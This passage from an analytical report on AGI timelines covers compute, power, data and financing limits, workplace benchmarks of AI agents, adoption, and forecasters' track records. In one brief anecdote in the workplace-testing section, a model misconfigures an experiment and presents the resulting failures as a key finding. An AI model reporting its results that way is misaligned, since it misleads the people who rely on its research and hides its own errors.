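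His distinction matters more for 2027 forecasts than for 2032 ones. A forecast of SAR next year is almost entirely a claim about speed. A delay of two or three years would make it wrong, but SAR would still arrive before the end of 2030. Evidence should also be able to shift a general scepticism about rapid change, and METR's assessment is some evidence, even if it concerns one company and one kind of task.

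### Measurements that would separate the readings

Anthropic could settle part of the argument by disclosing how fast its experiment compute has grown since October 2025. If compute has stayed on the old trend, that would rule out Tadepalli's main alternative explanation, while growth at twice the trend would reduce how much of the speedup can be attributed to AI. The company could also ask its researchers OpenAI's question about what they would give up to keep their AI, compared with having no AI at all. Better still, it could run a trial, randomly assigning some projects to an older model for a month and having reviewers judge the research without knowing which model each team had used.

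The shape of the AECI curve will help distinguish a one-time speedup from a compounding one, but this will take time. If the change in late 2025 was a single step, scores should keep rising by about 29 points a year. If AI's help is compounding, and the pace doubles again over the year from October 2026, scores should rise by about 42 points in that year. After six months, the two paths would be less than three points apart, which is too little to tell a feedback loop from one unusually good model. After twelve months, they would be 13 points apart. If the AI Futures Project is right, SAR could arrive before the difference is clear.

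An assessment with the same access at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would test the catch-up account. If that account is right, OpenAI should show no second speed-up, since it had its own in 2024, but if AI is driving the acceleration, a speed-up should appear wherever researchers have comparable models. METR could also repeat its evaluation-design task with Anthropic's unreleased models. If AI already has the research taste of a median researcher, as the February 2027 date requires, METR's staff should find some of the evaluations those models design worth using.

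## Checking whether compute, power, data and money will last

Most of the forecasts described so far assume that AI companies can keep multiplying the compute they use, but they probably can't for long after 2030. If AGI depends on scale, it is most likely to arrive while scale is growing fastest, and less likely to arrive in any given year after growth slows.

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting between 2027 and 2029, around the time developers run out of natural text. At that pace, repeating the scaling of the first six or so years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. If AI has not reached the crucial thresholds before the slowdown, they could be decades away.

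Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November. The figure for algorithms, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is a best guess with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading language models | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
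| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 10 times |

Training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 and chip performance by a factor of 1.49, which together account for the growth in compute by a factor of about 5.2. But the compute in the largest training runs is growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Developers can sustain that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips or by training for longer.

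Developers will soon gain little by training models for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

### Five years or seventeen

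If compute quadruples every year, a thousandfold increase takes five years, because 4⁵ is 1,024. If companies stopped increasing their spending on chips and the chips kept improving at today's pace, compute would grow by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 17 years. If that slowdown came at the end of 2030, the next thousandfold increase would be complete in early 2048 instead of late 2035.

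An invented forecast shows how a slowdown in compute growth would affect a timeline. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute has a 15% chance of producing AGI, if AGI has not already arrived. The chance is then 9% a year if compute grows fourfold annually, and 3% if it grows 1.5-fold. If growth slows from the first rate to the second at the end of 2030, the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 falls only from 44% to 36%, but the median year moves from 2034 to 2041. The slowdown therefore affects a median in the 2030s much more than the chance of AGI by 2032.

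The example leaves out better algorithms. It also assumes that reaching AGI depends on scale. If AGI instead needs an idea that someone could discover using a small computer, the chance of reaching AGI in a given year depends more on how many people and AI systems are looking for that idea, and there is less reason to expect the chance to peak before 2030.

### Chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the computing power in operation. Without new chips, the two companies could expand only until they had taken over the rest.

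The two companies would hold about 80% of the world's compute around 2031 if they started at 20% in May 2026, when Epoch AI published the estimate, and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled. If the world's total grew only 2.5 times a year, the current rate for new capacity, they would reach 80% in spring 2029. Google, Meta and xAI also want chips, so the limit could come sooner.

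After that, the leading companies could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that to sustain fourfold annual growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop, because companies that hold their spending constant still add chips every year.

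Chips are already scarce. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that spot prices for compute have risen more than 40% since a trough in February. Memory is a growing part of the problem, and now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. New capacity was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

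### How the 2024 projection has held up

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing four times a year. It considered power, chip production, data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays in the calculation. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, as The Decoder noted, and about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

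The projection was on course in mid-2025. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 used 25 times GPT-4's compute and came out 28 months later, so compute grew almost exactly fourfold a year. Reaching the 2030 figure would take another 400-fold increase, or a tripling every year from Grok 4's release.

Growth in training compute since then is harder to measure because developers of closed models publish little about their compute. If nobody has yet trained a larger model than Grok 4, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from now on. Companies may also choose not to build the largest model they can. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. The 2024 study assessed feasibility, and Epoch AI's later report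 *AI in 2030* still finds growth to 2030 feasible for every input. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Electricity and grid connections

The largest data centres now draw close to one gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. Epoch AI and the power research institute EPRI projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the highest power draw at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site would draw four gigawatts in mid-2028 and 16 in early 2030, so electricity should not limit training runs before 2030 if construction keeps pace.

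Construction might not keep pace, since larger sites take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave the example of Meta's Hyperion site, which it expected in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after work began. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion sooner, with the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. But today's largest site has the capacity of 1.5 million, and the record has been doubling every seven months. At that pace, the largest site would reach about six million by January 2028, so growth in the record will have slowed unless someone opens a site larger than Hyperion.

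Land that already has permits and a large grid connection is scarce, but AI companies can use several sites instead of one very large one. Anthropic is leasing 1.43 gigawatts of capacity at five sites from different developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that using several developers lets Anthropic add capacity in parallel.

### Text and its substitutes

The stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Longterm Wiki, a reference site, cites a projection by Epoch AI that developers will use it all up between 2026 and 2032. Data is the only one of the four inputs whose limit developers might already have reached, but it also has the most substitutes.

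Developers can use models to generate training text, or train a small model on a larger one's output (distillation). An early example of distillation, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers can also build environments that train models on automatically graded tasks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments.

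The substitutes have limits. Distillation takes relatively little compute to reach a level that a larger model has already reached, but it does not by itself produce a model better than the best available. Practice is mostly limited to work that a computer can check. *Slowdown After 2028* adds that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already picked up in pretraining. If so, a shortage of text would eventually hold back reinforcement learning too. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 make that less likely for mathematics but leave the question open for fields without automatic checks.

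### Money at the end of 2026

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $777 billion in 2026, up from $416 billion in 2025. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth until 2030. If they are right, money will be the first input to become a limit, from about 2028. But their forecasts have been too low before. The Next Web (2026) reports that their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

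Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle can no longer pay for much more growth in capital spending with the cash from their operations. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing 70% a year and their cash from operations 23%, which put spending on course to overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026. All five are still profitable, but they will have to fund further increases from savings, loans or new shares.

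Anthropic's finances are under the same strain. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It had an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it bought expensive compute at short notice. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, largely on compute and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 to $175 billion in compute payments outside that total.

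The commitments are less alarming in the short run. Only $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It raised another $93.5 billion by selling shares to the public in November.

But the day after the listing, Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*), and the Nasdaq index lost its gains for the year. Anthropic's shares were still above their offering price. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) describes doubts about whether AI spending will pay off quickly enough.

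Revenue growth is the answer to doubts about whether the money will last. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If it then tripled each year, it would approach $1 trillion in August 2028, not far below the capital spending that analysts expect that year. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, but at that quarterly rate its revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. You and Bye also point out that tripling can't go on for long, because in about six years the two companies' revenue would equal the current world economy. By around 2032, either growth will have slowed or AI will have transformed the economy.

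Lenders were willing to finance Anthropic before most of this revenue existed. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's chips and data centres, and concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Most of the lenders have some protection from Broadcom or Google, which profit from supplying the hardware. Lenders charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75% on the $4.5 billion of debt that had no such backing. These guarantees spread the risk less widely than they seem to, because a collapse in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic and its guarantors at the same time.

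The autumn sell-off came after that analysis. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so if investors lose confidence now, the effect on compute would appear mostly from late 2028. That could undermine forecasts for 2029 to 2032 but would have little effect on those for 2027.

### Whether better algorithms can make up the difference

Progress may slow less than compute growth does, because better algorithms and data let developers do more with the same chips. The table shows how many years the next thousandfold increase in effective compute would take. The last column assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

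| Algorithms now improve | Compute grows 4 times a year | Compute grows 1.5 times, algorithms unaffected | Compute grows 1.5 times, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| 3 times a year | 2.8 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| 10 times a year | 1.9 | 2.6 | 6.4 |

If algorithmic progress is unaffected, the overall pace of progress falls by only about 25–40%, and the yearly chance of AGI peaks at a low level. If algorithmic progress slows too, the overall pace falls by about 70%.

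Some evidence supports the last column. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. Most of the measured gain from the LSTM to modern transformers came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. Some of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ideas on more chips. But the researchers extrapolated to modern models from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller, and did not test improvements in data or in the later stages of training.

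However, models improved considerably during 2025 although training compute grew little. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation, and gains from data may depend less on scale. Companies are also getting more out of the chips that serve their customers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make running a model about three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold. The chips this frees can go to training and to experiments, which automated researchers will also need.

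## Checking what AI systems still cannot do at work

Even with more chips, AGI will not arrive by 2032 if models still can't do ordinary jobs. Two tests come close to measuring functional equivalence directly. In both, AI attempts whole pieces of real work, and people judge the results as a client or employer would.

### The Remote Labor Index

The first test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses freelance projects, most of which a professional had already completed for a client. The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork. They excluded physical work, projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a site's search ranking), and work that reviewers could not judge in a web browser. They bought 550 past projects from 358 experienced freelancers, added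 some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after checking. These cover 23 categories, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the judges agreed 94% of the time. The judges do not use a detailed marking scheme because, in early trials, an AI could satisfy every item and still produce an unprofessional design. The main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

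The best score rose slowly at first, then very quickly. The July figure below comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November one from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date | Best agent | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
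| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, the latest score has a sampling error of about six points either way.

Some of the rise comes from better testing. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But more time and software had not helped much on their own, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only 4%. The latest jump probably comes from a better model, because Anthropic lists Fable 5.2's immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1, at 17.9%.

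The score is not a percentage of the way to human level. Human level is somewhere below 100%, because a second professional would not match the first on every project either. The index also excludes teamwork and client contact, so even a perfect score would not show that AI can do them. Brand and Burnham add that the brief contains everything the agent needs, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants. They expect high scores to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

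Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks, so a forecaster who has seen only one test could badly misjudge how AI would do on another. In February 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, the best model on OpenAI's GDPval test matched or beat human experts 74% of the time. GDPval covers 44 occupations and its tasks take people about seven hours, but most of them involve research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mainly of visual and audio work.

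### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on jobs that its own staff do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. Staff then graded the work against the requirements they set for one another.

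In the round published on 17 November, Hong found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

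Hong and colleagues describe an example from October in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a competent researcher would have suspected the set-up.

"None on any task" understates what AI can do, because Epoch AI removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and its staff now partly automate that step. But a score of 82% can overstate how much of the work is done, because the requirements that models miss may be the hardest ones, and someone still has to find and fix each mistake.

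### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. If a manager corrects it on Monday, the correction will affect its work on Tuesday only if someone includes it in the model's input again, or if the model saved a note and reads it. Dwarkesh Patel made this kind of lasting learning the core of his definition of AGI, and GPT-5 scored zero on it in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

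Notes work well for facts and rules but less well for skills that people find hard to put into words. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style and asked it for a graphic. The model's graphic was cluttered, while a staff designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

Newer models get more out of their notes. When Anthropic had models play the card game *Slay the Spire*, a notes file improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Developers could also regularly retrain a model on what its copies had learned in thousands of workplaces, which no human workforce can do. No one knows whether either method would give an AI the experience of an employee with two years on the job. The two workplace tests cannot show this because each gives a model only one attempt, so they measure something like a new employee's performance on the first day.

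### Reliability over long work

Small error rates compound over a long job. If a job has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result, the job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same calculation to language models in 2023. He argued that each word a model writes has some chance of making its answer wrong, so the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length. He concluded that such models were doomed. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from an error, but agents now test their work and correct it. AI has finished week-long software tasks, so his claim no longer holds as he put it.

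Checking and retrying change the sum a great deal. In this table, the AI checks every step and gets one more attempt when the check finds a mistake:

| Success per step | Share of mistakes the check catches | Does the retry repeat the mistake? | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | No retry | 37% |
| 99% | Half | Rarely (1%) | 60% |
| 99% | Nine in ten | Rarely (1%) | 90% |
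| 99% | Nine in ten | Half the time | 58% |
| 99.9% | None | No retry | 90% |

A check that catches nine in ten mistakes therefore helps about as much as a model that makes a tenth as many. The AI could instead check only the finished job and start again if the job has failed. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, five attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. This works only if the final check is reliable and the AI can safely repeat the job, as it can when running a program but not when emailing a client.

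In programming and mathematics, tests and proof checkers catch most mistakes. In other fields, the checker is often another AI, and AIs have been poor judges of finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.25%, so at least 65% of its approvals were wrong. An imperfect critic can still improve results, as the critic agent did in the July tests.

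Uncorrected mistakes can keep AI models from completing sales tasks. EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) describes a software company's test of 49 models on 36 sales tasks. Most leading models scored 85 to 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. If a task had nine independent requirements and a model had an 88% chance of meeting each one, it would fully complete the task about 32% of the time.

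But compounding errors can't be the main problem everywhere, because on the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the time a professional needed increases. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a musician can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of when AI will be able to do this wider range of work.

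### Judgement without a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning works less well on tasks where no program can score a model's attempts. Developers then have to rely on people, who are slow and expensive, or on AI judges, which share the weaknesses of the models they grade.

*DAYJOB* (2026), a test by Surge AI, which sells training data, includes a tax question from a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024. She asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that she could exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax on either date. It did not mention, as a good accountant would have, that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through.

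Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, argued in his 2026 reply with Quattrociocchi and Capraro that such failures are a sign that models imitate the products of understanding without having it. Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, is more favourable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls it "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps have become harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or invented facts.

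The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that these gaps can close. No program can check whether a client would accept a logo or a floor plan, yet the best score on such work rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months. Training evidently improves at least some kinds of judgement that can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI's results suggest that AI systems are improving more slowly at deciding which question to ask and noticing when a result is wrong.

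### Transfer to fields with little data

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that skill alone proves little if the system has practised on millions of examples. In 2024 he said that language models mostly apply patterns they have memorised and would not lead to AGI on their own. His ARC tests therefore use puzzles unlike anything in the training data. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal.

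GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and had in effect matched human performance. The result contradicts only the claim that such models can't handle new problems efficiently. According to MindStudio, a software company, the ARC Prize team cautioned that a full score does not prove general intelligence. OpenAI also ran the model with software that preserves its reasoning between steps, while the older models it was compared with ran without that software.

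A second check compares a commercial game with its sequel. *Slay the Spire* is nearly ten years old, so models have been trained on a lot of text about it, but its sequel came out only this year. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's, which is easier. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best human players win about 85% and 95% of theirs. Relative to those players, the model did no worse in the sequel, so its skill does not come only from text about the original.

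The two games are similar, however, and both give quick and clear feedback. Tax lawyers and hospital managers learn from unpublished cases whose outcomes may take years to become clear. Much of the doubt that Tadepalli attributes to people with long timelines concerns this kind of data. An AI that learns efficiently would need less of it but would still need some, so somebody would first have to let it into the workplace.

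### Physical skill

Robots cannot learn from the internet the way language models do, because text and video contain almost no record of force, balance or touch. Practice on a real machine is slow, and mistakes break things. LeCun has made this his main argument, and he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that develops "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in a physical situation. He maintains that larger language models will not reach human level without world models. Most respondents to the AAAI survey also doubted that scaling would be enough.

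In 2022, LeCun said that no text-trained model, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because nobody writes it down. Language models soon answered such questions correctly, but describing the result of an action is still much easier than making a robot perform it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that robots struggle in unstructured surroundings, with the notable exception of self-driving cars, which are now in use on a mass scale and have promising early safety records.

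Progress in simulation is faster. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Simulated practice is cheap and safe, and AI may also help design better robots. But simulators leave out much of what makes working in a real kitchen difficult for a robot.

A bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022 shows how much further AI has advanced in mental skills than in physical ones. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would fail at least three of five tasks, including turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Anthropic now describes the first as an everyday research task that Fable 5.2 makes more efficient. AI still looks likely to fail the second in 2029.

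Slow progress in robotics counts against early dates for milestones that include physical work, such as HLMI, but not against early dates for TED-AI or LEAP's milestone.

### Ability and adoption

AI could be able to do a job for years before many employers used it. The best-known argument that adoption will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticising AI hype. It separates four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The last stage can go only as fast as people and institutions change, however quickly researchers invent methods. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the building and the work around many small motors, which took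 decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course, and to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require evidence of safety.

Their argument is mainly about AI's effects, so it does not rule out an early date for a milestone such as TED-AI, which can be reached without anyone using the system. But if AI can learn some jobs only by doing them, slow adoption would also slow gains in ability. Self-driving cars, for example, needed years on real roads, and safety limits restricted how fast companies could expand.

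The economic evidence from 2026 fits slow adoption so far. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found no rise in profit margins or inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. The revenue figure is the stronger evidence, because competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers, which would keep margins flat but should still raise revenue per worker after inflation.

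Individual workers report more change than company accounts show. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers said that AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. This is evidence that AI replaces some human work, but it does not show how many jobs have gone, because the colleague may now be doing something else. Epoch AI also calculates that national statistics understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. That correction concerns the building of AI, so it does not show whether AI's users have become more productive.

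Weak effects today are a poor guide to 2030, because the benefit of an AI assistant rises abruptly as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour, and reviewing an AI's attempt takes ten minutes. If 16% of attempts are good enough, the worker saves nothing, because reviewing takes as much time as the good attempts save. At 41%, the worker saves a quarter of the time, and at 90%, almost three-quarters. The first two rates are roughly the best scores on the Remote Labor Index in July and November. Company accounts from before the autumn therefore mostly reflect models that were barely worth using for such work.

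There are also good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need. According to Epoch AI, the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, faster than the price of any other transformative technology has fallen. Epoch AI also estimates that the chips now on order or under construction could run more AI agents than the United States has workers. An AI that was functionally equivalent to an employee could use the same software, follow the same instructions and attend the same meetings as the person it replaced, so a company would not have to redesign its work first.

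This last reason applies only once AI can learn a job and do it reliably. Until then, companies have to rearrange their work around its weaknesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electric motors holds. Even after that, questions of legal liability and professional licensing would remain, and cheaper models would not make courts or medical regulators decide them faster. A forecast of AGI by 2032 could therefore be correct even if many people were still doing jobs that AI could do.

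## Weighing forecasters by their record and combining them

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Both deadlines passed decades ago, and people who distrust every date for AGI often cite these two forecasts first.

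Famous failures are an unfair sample of forecasts because people remember them for being wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including sceptical arguments by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) had already examined a larger sample of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 that had already failed followed much the same pattern as the rest.

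Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions did not differ from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from a misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The column they took for "expert" recorded how someone had reached a prediction, not who the person was, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, people working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. Expertise was associated with different dates, but we cannot tell from the data whose dates were better.

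Every prediction that had come due by 2012 was wrong because AGI did not exist, so the failures cannot be used to tell good methods from bad ones. Recent forecasts also don't fit the phrase "always twenty years away", since the Metaculus median for general AI has fallen from 35 years away in early 2022 to less than four now. Today's forecasters also have measured trends, which Simon and Minsky lacked. But Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they predict badly. A trend line is a safe guide to AGI only if grind is enough to reach it. The old failures are therefore a good reason to spread a forecast over a wide range of dates, but a weaker reason to favor late dates.

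### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

On 24 October 2026 Todd compared recent forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers and other experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had expected it slightly too early. Todd also scored his own forecasts, including some he had made as a member of the LEAP panel.

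| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters), $225 billion (Todd) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

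Todd had expected FrontierMath to reach 97% only in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, although early progress on a benchmark is closer to multiplication. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the equivalent gain from 10% is to 20% rather than 12%.

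His revenue forecast may turn out too high, since the two companies had reached only $105 billion by the end of August. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

When company leaders say "in six months", Todd suggests reading it as "in six to 18 months", or up to three times as long. The same adjustment turns Demis Hassabis's October forecast of AGI in two to three years into a range from October 2028 to October 2035. That range is useful mainly as a warning, because a correction that works for six-month claims may be quite wrong for three-year ones.

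### Mathematics, 28 years early

The largest miss concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. The 2023 survey had put it at 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, so the date had, if anything, moved later during a year of rapid progress.

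AI did it in less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Both are Millennium Prize problems. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

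Forecasters who had to give probabilities look less mistaken than the 2054 date suggests. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise does not prove that any of these people were badly calibrated. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthroughs. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

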